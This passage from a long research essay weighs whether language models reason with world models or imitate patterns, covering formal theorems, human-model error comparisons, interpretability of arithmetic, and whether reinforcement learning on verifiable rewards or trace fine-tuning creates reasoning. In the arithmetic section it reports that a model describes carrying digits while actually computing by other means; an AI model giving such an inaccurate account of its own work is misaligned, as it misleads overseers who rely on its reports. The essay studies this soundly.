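Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals concern only the next state, one can't recover any useful bound on the transition probabilities from its choices, even if the agent is perfect at all such goals. To get the ball under B immediately, for example, an agent needs to know which command is most likely to put it there, but not how likely.

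### Recovering the cup machine from an agent's choices

The proof uses goals that work like bets. In the cup example, an experimenter who knows nothing about the machine gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the ball then goes from A to B on at most *k* of ten tries, or if it presses a blue button and the ball then does so on more than *k* tries. Between tries, the agent brings the ball back to A. The goal has depth 21 because each try has two sub-goals and the button press adds one.

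The experimenter repeats the offer with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes only which button the agent presses first. At *k* = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance of coming true, so a perfect agent presses blue. At *k* = 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so it presses red. The switch at seven gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7, which happens to be exactly right. Any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, and more tries would narrow the range. An agent with δ = 0.5 has more leeway and might switch at six or eight. The experimenter recovers the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

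Richens and colleagues also tried to recover world models from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, whose competence is always uneven, although the test environment was very small.

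### What the theorem leaves open

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the goals in the proof require little skill beyond deciding which bet is more likely to pay off. After the first button press, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually make all ten tries. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming what it proves, because it starts with an agent that bets well on every transition and concludes that the agent's policy contains the odds. The conclusion is still informative because it specifies how precise those odds must be. But an agent could be good at ordinary tasks and bad at bets of this kind.

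The theorem also concerns only what one could work out from an agent's behaviour. A huge look-up table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet its conditions and so would "contain" a world model, though Li and colleagues would not say the table has one. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. To conclude that a neural network contains a compact model, one also needs the earlier point about limited memory.

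Above all, the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at all goals up to some depth, in a small, unchanging environment they can fully observe. Nobody has shown that a particular language model is competent at all goals up to a useful depth, and a conversation or a software project is not that kind of environment. Good scores on many tasks make the conclusion more plausible for the parts of the world those tasks cover, but they don't quantify the error.

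### Replies and extensions

Several papers have since weakened the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes extended it to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. Under this extension, a perfect agent must have a model of its environment even if it observes nothing, because the goals refer to hidden states. The agent needs the odds to choose its bet, though it may win without ever observing that it has won. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without such a model. Language models receive only text, so it matters whether we set them goals about the text or about the world it describes.

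Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires competence only on average, instead of on every goal, which is much closer to what a benchmark measures. It also proves that agents with a partial view need a memory that separates histories with clearly different prospects. But an agent has to draw only the distinctions its tasks test. Even an agent with a perfect record on the bets may not know the counterfactuals. It can know that the swap command works seven times in ten without knowing whether a different command would have moved the ball on the particular try that failed.

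Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that we shouldn't require an agent to be uniformly competent. They prove that, for any fixed standard, an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state will fall below it on some sufficiently long goal. This is consistent with the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means such an agent can't be competent at every depth. Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since an agent can be completely wrong about parts of the world that its successes don't depend on. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of an environment we already understand.

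How much one can recover also depends on the kind of goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the information in a perfect policy for a single goal at *n* log *m* bits, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With three ball positions and two commands, that is three bits, far too few to describe the machine. More goals don't always help. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, even knowing the best actions for every possible reward doesn't determine the transition probabilities. If rewards depend on what happens next, the best actions usually do determine them.

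*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) is the extension closest to language models. It proves that an agent able to carry out a set of intentions expressed in language must have a partial world model covering the actions that serve those intentions. In its experiments, language models predicted how a robot arm's actions would affect blocks on a table. Planning with a language model as a full world model was slow and inaccurate. The robot earned higher rewards when the system consulted the language model only about actions likely to achieve their purpose. This supports the view that language models have usable but partial knowledge of how the world works.

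### Do different models converge?

Comparing models with one another provides further evidence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve because they are all approaching a model of the same reality. To measure similarity, they gave two networks the same items and compared which items each network placed closest together. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, even though they had learned from text rather than images, but the match was still far from complete.

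We would have less reason to expect networks to agree if each had simply learned its own heuristics. But networks can also agree because people made their data. Language models are trained on much of the same web text, and people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. Shared tasks can also produce agreement. Nayebi proves that, under certain assumptions, two agents that are nearly perfect on the same tasks must draw the same distinctions wherever those distinctions affect their decisions. Agreement between models may therefore reflect the tasks they share, and only indirectly the world.

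Shared mistakes are a useful check, because reality can't explain why models agree on something false. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday cause and effect. People and models found many of the same questions hard. One small model, Gemma 4 12B, had a correlation of 0.89 with people across question types. The researchers then looked for individual units in the network that responded to a question's specific content and others that responded to its abstract structure. They found both, but disturbing the units showed that the ones tied to content were mainly responsible for the human-like answers.

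This convergence is poor evidence for shared world models. The abstract representations may still do something, because the experiment measured what makes a model resemble people, and people were right only 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, and both resembled people less. Structure may matter more for accuracy than for resemblance to people.

### Failures on small variations

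The same study gives an example that the world-model view must explain. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both people and models correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, both tend to answer incorrectly, although the soup can only get colder. The two cases differ by one word, and any usable model of soup and stoves should cover both.

Sutskever has become more troubled by this sort of failure. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, they began by discussing the "jaggedness" of models, meaning their mixture of impressive successes and odd failures. Sutskever compared models to a student who has drilled extensively for competitions but generalises worse than a talented student who has practised little. In another of his examples, a coding model fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first while fixing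 the second. Wegner, a newsletter writer, takes this to show that the model has no lasting, coherent picture of the program.

A defender of world models could answer that the model's knowledge comes in pieces, as Lu and colleagues describe, and that a piece is missing where it fails. This is a good explanation of failures on unfamiliar subjects but a poor one for soup on a table, where the missing piece would have to be tiny. The defender could also answer that the network may represent the situation correctly but fail to use the representation, which the theorem allows. But then the world model could also go unused when heuristics produce a right answer, so the defender needs separate evidence that the network was using it when it succeeded.

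## The case that the two accounts are compatible

Given this mixture of success and failure, some researchers reject the choice between the two accounts. They think a system can learn to reason by imitation, and some add that it can reason without a world model. On this view, a mistake about soup is evidence of how a model reasons, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason.

### Reasoning as behaviour and as search

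In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that reasoning "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They point to the visible behavior of reasoning models, which imitate a person thinking out loud, use their own text as material for the next step, and sometimes detect an error and change course. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying other people before they grasp the principles, and adults rely on shortcuts they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie would retire the 2021 metaphor of language models as "stochastic parrots" because a parrot doesn't learn from its own utterances.

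They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it and a model without common sense may not detect that its answer is absurd. They compare this kind of reasoning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast thinking, which is usually good enough but prone to bias.

Much of this argument depends on the definition. Fodor allowed that mimicked steps can work better than guessing, so he could accept everything Kempt and Lavie describe and still say that the model hasn't learned the structure of the problem.

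Nwadike and colleagues offer a narrower definition that is easier to test. They treat reasoning as a search through a series of states, where each state comes from the one before,

*s*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*s*ₜ₋₁),

and the search stops when some condition on the problem and the current state holds. Both the choice of the next step *f*ₜ and the number of steps must depend on what the search has found so far. Following three stated swaps of cups hardly qualifies, because the puzzle fixes every step in advance. Finding a way to bring the ball to B when some swaps are forbidden does qualify, because the solver has to try moves and decide when to stop.

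Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly, and from what they call comprehension, which gets answers from learned associations. In one benchmark question, Sammy wants to be where the people are, and the model must choose where he might go. It can answer just by associating "people" with the option "populated areas".

They also reject the idea that reasoning requires a world model, arguing that it confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic puzzles come with explicit rules, so a reasoner doesn't need to have learned how the physical world behaves. They are right about the physical world, but a search still needs states and a correct way of moving between them. In the cup puzzle the state is the ball's position, and a network that represents and updates it has a small world model in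 the sense this dispute uses. Their argument does allow much of that model to be in the written trace instead of in the network.

### Two methods for adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a clear case of a model that has learned to describe one method but uses another. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. It breaks the network's activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and follows how these features influence one another.

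To add 36 and 59, the network uses two paths at once. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 favours answers that end in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The network reaches this answer without carrying a one, which works because any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

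When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in this longer exchange as well and found the same features at work. Their explanation is that the model learned these two things in different ways. It learned to explain addition by simulating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments to the network improved its results. (Reasoning traces can misdescribe a model's computation too.)

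The explanation about carrying therefore imitates recorded reasoning, while the answer came from a method that people don't usually write down. This fits well with the view that the two accounts are compatible, but it leaves open whether the internal method counts as a world model.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier concluded that language models add and subtract with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four open models, including Llama 3 8B. When that model completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and their combined effect is enough to produce the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, could account for most of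 the model's success, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule.

They then switched off the neurons behind one type of heuristic at a time. On the questions that heuristic applied to, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall further because the remaining heuristics still favoured the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to zero. The bag of heuristics also fails in ways that column addition would not. When Llama 3 8B got a sum wrong, plenty of heuristics usually applied to it, but their combined push towards the right answer tended to be weaker than for sums it got right.

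Still, the line between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is less clear than the title suggests, because a few narrow rules can combine into a sound method. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combined with an estimate that is off by less than 5, this rule always gives the right sum.

A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes work that found something closer to an algorithm. In this account, a model represents each number as a point on a helix. Position along the helix gives the number's rough size, while several cycles record properties such as its last digit. The model adds with a "Clock algorithm", which works somewhat like moving the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour dial, moving the hand nine hours on from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 15. When the researchers changed the network's activity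 to represent another number on the helix, its output changed accordingly. Nikankin and colleagues think such periodic features are only part of the mechanism. But they grant that their categories reflect the patterns people can recognise, so some of their heuristics could be parts of an algorithm seen one neuron at a time.

The Anthropic researchers also found that Haiku uses its feature for adding 6 and 9 when nobody has asked for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. It used the feature to combine the volume number with the journal's founding date and predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A trick that depended on text looking like an arithmetic exercise wouldn't work on a citation. The feature covers only one pair of digits, but it represents a fact about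 addition that the model can use in many contexts.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three levels of understanding, so a model's understanding need not be all or nothing. At the lowest level, a model has a concept that unites different appearances of the same thing. At the next, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the highest, it relies on a compact circuit that connects facts instead of on memorised facts. A model may reach the highest level in one domain and not in another. The paper also argues that models differ from people in using many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel.

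### People as the standard

Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that people are so different from language models. When a language model fails on a trivially altered question, critics often conclude that it only matches patterns, and they assume that people would use an abstract model of the situation. To test this assumption, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 questions in 11 categories, such as whether an object moves or gets wet and which way someone is facing. Each question has a blank and two possible answers, which are outcomes in some questions and causes in others. People often give the wrong answer about what happens to soup on a table, but when told that the soup got colder, they can usually work out that it was on the table.

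Irrelevant details also affected the answers. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of him, and the same is true of a painting to his north. People were right about compass directions 64% of the time for distant things and 58% of the time for nearby ones, and models also did worse with nearby things. The researchers suggest that a painting makes people think of a room, where they rarely use compass directions. In a follow-up that changed only one noun, people correctly said in 79% of cases that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so about stew.

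These mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Later in the session, the researchers asked a second group of 70 people to retry the questions they had missed. People tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them.

To find what makes a model's answers human-like, Studdiford and Lupyan disturbed its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. To tell content heads from abstract ones, they ran Gemma 4 12B on a question and replaced one head's activity with what it had been on a slightly different question. The two questions differed either in a word that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "mountain" in place of "painting", or in one that should, such as "south" in place of "north". Removing the abstract heads reduced the model's similarity to people even less than removing heads at random did.

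The study also gives little support to the idea that the abstract heads produced the correct answers. Across 15 models, removing content heads also reduced accuracy more than removing abstract ones, although the statistical evidence for this was much weaker. The researchers conclude that people and models share a process in which the whole situation, including details that shouldn't matter, prompts the answer. They argue that this suits everyday life, where the details usually matter. An abstract model is more useful for well-defined problems such as arithmetic, which people find hard without pen and paper.

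The claim of a shared mechanism is only half supported. The researchers could switch off parts of a model, but for people they had to infer the mechanism from similar errors. Some of those errors may also come from sensible readings of an odd question. Someone who hears about stew and then about a stove may assume that Ali means to heat the stew. That answer would draw on knowledge of what people do with stew, so sensitivity to content could come from a richer model of the situation. The answer about the painting is harder to defend this way.

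Pattern matching can also achieve more than people often assume. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that language models can make sense of text in which nonsense has replaced most or all of the content words. One model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Lupyan calls pattern matching the key ingredient of real intelligence.

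If Studdiford and Lupyan are right, failing a reworded question doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason, because by that test people couldn't reason either. This answers one argument, but it doesn't show that models reason well. The researchers point out that a person who gets the painting wrong can also reconsider and see the mistake. They don't rule out abstract world models in either people or machines.

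People and models also fail in different ways. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine language models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while 100 people got 50.5% and 80.5% right. Most of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were still a trick.

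This is good evidence against the idea that models simply fail where people do, but the comparison isn't quite even. Many of the models had memorised some of the riddles, and the better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but a person who has often heard the cowboy riddle might also blurt out the horse's name. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so a model had little chance to correct its first answer.

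Extended reasoning makes models more like people in some respects. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others do so half the time. A player tries buttons for two to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and perfect play would succeed in 68%. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse at gathering it. A model may therefore reason like a person in one part of a task but not in another.

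### Does the compatible view predict anything?

A critic can object that the compatible view fits any result, because its defenders can credit a world model when a language model succeeds and blame heuristics when it fails. Kempt and Lavie expect the same brittleness that Fodor does. Nwadike and colleagues tell researchers to check whether the steps are valid and affect the answer, but their definition gives no way to predict which models will pass. To do more than redescribe results, defenders of the view have to predict when a model will reason step by step and when it will fall back on familiar patterns.

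Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) make a prediction of this kind in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that the outcome depends on how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. Suppose every line of a cup solution states where the ball is. The next position then depends only on the current one and the next swap, so there are nine cases to learn (three positions times three swaps). A model that knows them can solve a puzzle with forty swaps, although such puzzles have about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ different solutions. If the lines list only the swaps, the model has to work out the answer from the whole sequence at once, which is much closer to pattern recognition.

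Nadgir and colleagues prove that, for data with this structure, the number of examples needed to cover most solutions grows at most in proportion to the number of distinct steps. In their experiments, small networks trained on as few as one in 10¹¹ of the possible solutions learned to produce more than 95% of them, as well as solutions much longer than any in the training data. These results go against the expectation that models trained to imitate steps will do poorly on new problems.

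Another of their experiments fits poorly with the world-model account. The researchers disguised the steps by relabelling the tokens with a different code in each part of the sequence. The simple structure remained, and a network that found it would have needed no more examples than before. The networks needed many more, roughly as many as the disguised steps required. Sutskever's argument that prediction pushes a network towards whatever produced the text suggests they would need fewer.

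The theory also implies a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to solve equations. It was more accurate when it wrote out the current equation after every operation, but also easier to disrupt. When they replaced the model's next operation with a random one 30% of the time, the version that wrote out the equation solved 190 problems, while a version that never did solved 428. The second version may have done better because it was getting the answer from the original problem and largely ignoring its own steps.

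Defenders of the other two accounts can each claim these results as support. Fodor could say that chaining nine memorised steps is what he meant by combining reasoning steps from the training data. A defender of world models could say that the nine steps are the complete rules of the cup game, so a model that has learned them has learned how that world works. Both replies are fair, but only the compatible view, at least in the form that Nadgir and colleagues give it, predicted that success would depend on how often the traces state the ball's position.

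The evidence for larger models is less direct. When the researchers let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and a recent stretch of their own trace, less than a tenth as long as the average trace, both kept at least 90% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, they kept at least 65%. Real traces seem to have some of the structure that the theory describes, and perhaps less of it on harder questions. The theory concerns written steps, so it doesn't predict which method a network will use when it answers without any, as Haiku did with 36 + 59.

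## Does training on traces create abilities or bring out existing ones?

The small networks that Nadgir and colleagues trained had little to learn from besides step-by-step solutions. A large language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens, including many worked solutions, before a developer trains it on reasoning traces or rewards its answers. This later training may teach the model new methods, or it may only get the model to use methods it learned in pretraining. If it does only the latter, we have to look to pretraining to explain how the model reasons.

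### Training without a trace dataset

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in training a model without the traces. DeepSeek-AI created R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags.

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward *r* with those of the whole group:

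*A* = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and we count only the reward for correctness, each correct attempt gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. When a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. The method therefore works only if the starting model can already solve a fair share of the problems at least occasionally.

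R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It made about 5.3 million attempts during those steps. Its traces also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

R1-Zero was never given a dataset of reasoning traces, but its pretraining text did contain some. DeepSeek-AI reports that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers think this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve.

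As a check, they ran RLVR on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. These gains can't have come from the traces of OpenAI's reasoning models. But a model built for mathematics was trained on plenty of solutions written by people, so the check doesn't rule out other recorded reasoning as the source.

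The starting model mattered a great deal. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more did improve. Larger models may have had more ability to bring out, or they may learn more easily. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

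DeepSeek then distilled the finished R1 model into smaller models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples it supplied, without any reinforcement learning. R1 itself had been through both fine-tuning and RLVR. At 32 billion parameters, distillation worked much better than RLVR. A distilled Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a base model of the same size reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RLVR.

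R1's development suggests that far fewer traces might be enough. The first stage fine-tuned the V3 base model on only a few thousand traces, and the resulting model already scored 59.0%. RLVR then raised the score to 74.0%.

### A thousand traces or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 8 before training. A version trained on the full pool of 59,000 traces solved 16.

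They also improved the fine-tuned model without changing its weights. When the model was about to end its trace, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it counted again and found three. With this technique, the model solved 17 of the AIME problems.

In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained a model on just 817 traces, for problems chosen from tens of millions of candidates. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. They started from the same model as Muennighoff and colleagues but scored it by averaging 16 attempts per problem instead of using one, which probably explains the lower starting score. The model also improved on tests in Chinese, although the training set had no Chinese problems. On one of these, a test of primary-school mathematics, accuracy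 rose from 56.7% to 76.2%.

Since each trace had at most 16,384 tokens, the whole LIMO dataset had no more than about 13 million. That is far too little to teach a model all the algebra, geometry and number theory it needs for AIME, so the model must have known most of the math already. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was also already present and that their fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the 1,000-trace result, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights".

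A control experiment supports this reading. Ye and colleagues gave the same 817 traces to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. It scored only 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, an easier set of problems on which the newer model scored 94.8%. The traces alone were therefore not enough. However, both chat models had already been through some fine-tuning, so part of the newer model's advantage may come from that stage rather than from pretraining.

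| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base | RLVR only (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 traces (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 traces (Ye and colleagues) | 16.5% | 57.1% |

A small dataset can still teach something new if the lesson is small. In the raspberry example, the model knew how to count letters but stopped too soon. A thousand traces may be enough to teach a model to keep going and check its work, which helps it use what it already knows. People could agree on all of this and still differ on whether to say that the traces "created" the ability to solve AIME problems or "brought it out".

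More traces do seem to help. Training on 1,000 traces raised the score of Muennighoff and colleagues' model by about 23 percentage points. Training on DeepSeek's 800,000 brought a model of the same size about 23 points higher, to 72.6%. The two projects used different teachers, so part of the difference may come from the quality of the traces, which can matter more than quantity. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 examples from a public collection called NuminaMath, its AIME score fell to 6.5%.

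### Where the existing ability came from

If a model can already reason before it is trained on a trace dataset, it must have learned to do so from its earlier training. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this ability in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how adding a particular document to the training data and retraining the model would change its likelihood of giving a certain answer. The method relies on an approximation because retraining a model for every document would take far too much computation.

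The researchers estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and the rest required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The answer to a mathematics question almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

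This is good evidence against the simplest version of the imitation account, in which a model stitches together answers it remembers. But the methods the models learned may have been quite narrow. Ruis and colleagues found no sign that documents about one kind of problem, such as linear equations, helped with another, such as slopes. Layout also mattered. The correlation between the documents' influences on two questions was generally about 0.9 when the questions shared a layout and procedure, but only 0.55 for a pair that used the same mathematics with a different layout. A method tied to one type of problem, and partly to its layout, could still be a reasoning proxy. The researchers also chose easy questions, of types that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

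The study affects how we should interpret the results from a thousand traces, because worked solutions and explained code are also recorded reasoning. A model may have an ability before it is fine-tuned on traces and still have learned it from traces that people wrote.

### What a base model can do with many attempts

Another way to find out what RLVR adds is to give the base model more attempts. Researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

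pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.001, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,000 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time.

Allowing more attempts per problem can change which of two models solves more problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. RLVR raises this chance to 95% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 57 on average and the base model solves five. From 18 attempts onwards, the base model solves more on average, because its total keeps rising towards 100 while the trained model's cannot exceed 60.

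Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. RLVR models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at *k* = 128. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The researchers tried six versions of the RLVR algorithm and found little difference between them.

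The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. Part of the loss occurs because training makes the model's attempts more alike. But when the researchers made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, it still fell behind at large *k*.

High pass@k scores in mathematics may include lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 0.001 chance of being right on each attempt and about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A model's guesses aren't uniformly random, but some could still be right by luck.

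Yue and colleagues read the traces behind the base model's rarest successes to see if they were sound. On a set of school mathematics problems, at least one trace was valid for 24 of 25 questions. On AIME, the figure was five of six, after they set aside one unclear case. Six problems is very few, but the researchers found the same overall pattern in programming, where a wrong program seldom passes all its tests by luck. (In those programming experiments, the starting models had already been through fine-tuning, so they weren't true base models.)

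Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's traces, did consistently better than its base model, even when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that a teacher model can give a student model new reasoning patterns, while RLVR, at least in its current form, leaves a model within the limits of its base model.

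### Long problems

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue the opposite. They report that a model can learn new ways of solving problems through RLVR if the training runs for long enough and uses unfamiliar tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model seemed to fail however many times it tried.

Byrnes is open to this conclusion but doesn't think the paper proves it. The published curves stop at 256 attempts, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. Averaging over many problems and repeated runs reduces the effect of chance. Byrnes also has a more basic objection, which would apply even if the base model failed on as many attempts as researchers could run.

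Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, or one in 10²⁰, so in practice it never succeeds. If RLVR raises the chance to 95% per step, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. The trained model uses only steps that the base model could already take, so Byrnes would not call this a new solution method.

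This can happen even with a much better base model. If the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. On long problems, pass@k can't show whether a model lacks the method or uses it unreliably.

A defender of RLVR can answer that reliability is part of what we mean by ability. We wouldn't say that a child can do long division if they get each step right one time in ten. This is a fair reply if the question is what a model can do for a user, but it isn't evidence that RLVR created the steps.

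A measure that allows for length would be more informative. Yue and colleagues used one, called perplexity, which is based on the average probability a model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*T*) Σ log *P*(token *t* given the earlier text) ],

where *T* is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, whether the text has 20 tokens or 2,000. When the researchers measured the base model's perplexity on solutions written by its RLVR version, it was as low as on the base model's own more typical solutions. In other words, the base model found the trained model's reasoning quite unsurprising.

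But the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a single new idea may barely change it. Suppose the base model gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9 each, and the crucial token a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 without the crucial token. A solution could therefore depend on a step that the base model would almost never take and still have an ordinary perplexity.

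Long problems are also hard to train on, because if all 16 attempts fail, there is no success to reward. One remedy is a curriculum, a planned order of problems. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right solves a two-step problem 1% of the time, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts include a success. Once training has made the steps more reliable, the model can move on to longer problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model. This is the most plausible way for RLVR to produce something new, since a long sequence of familiar steps can be a method that the base model would never have put together, and most human mathematics is new in the same sense.

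### Knowing how and knowing when

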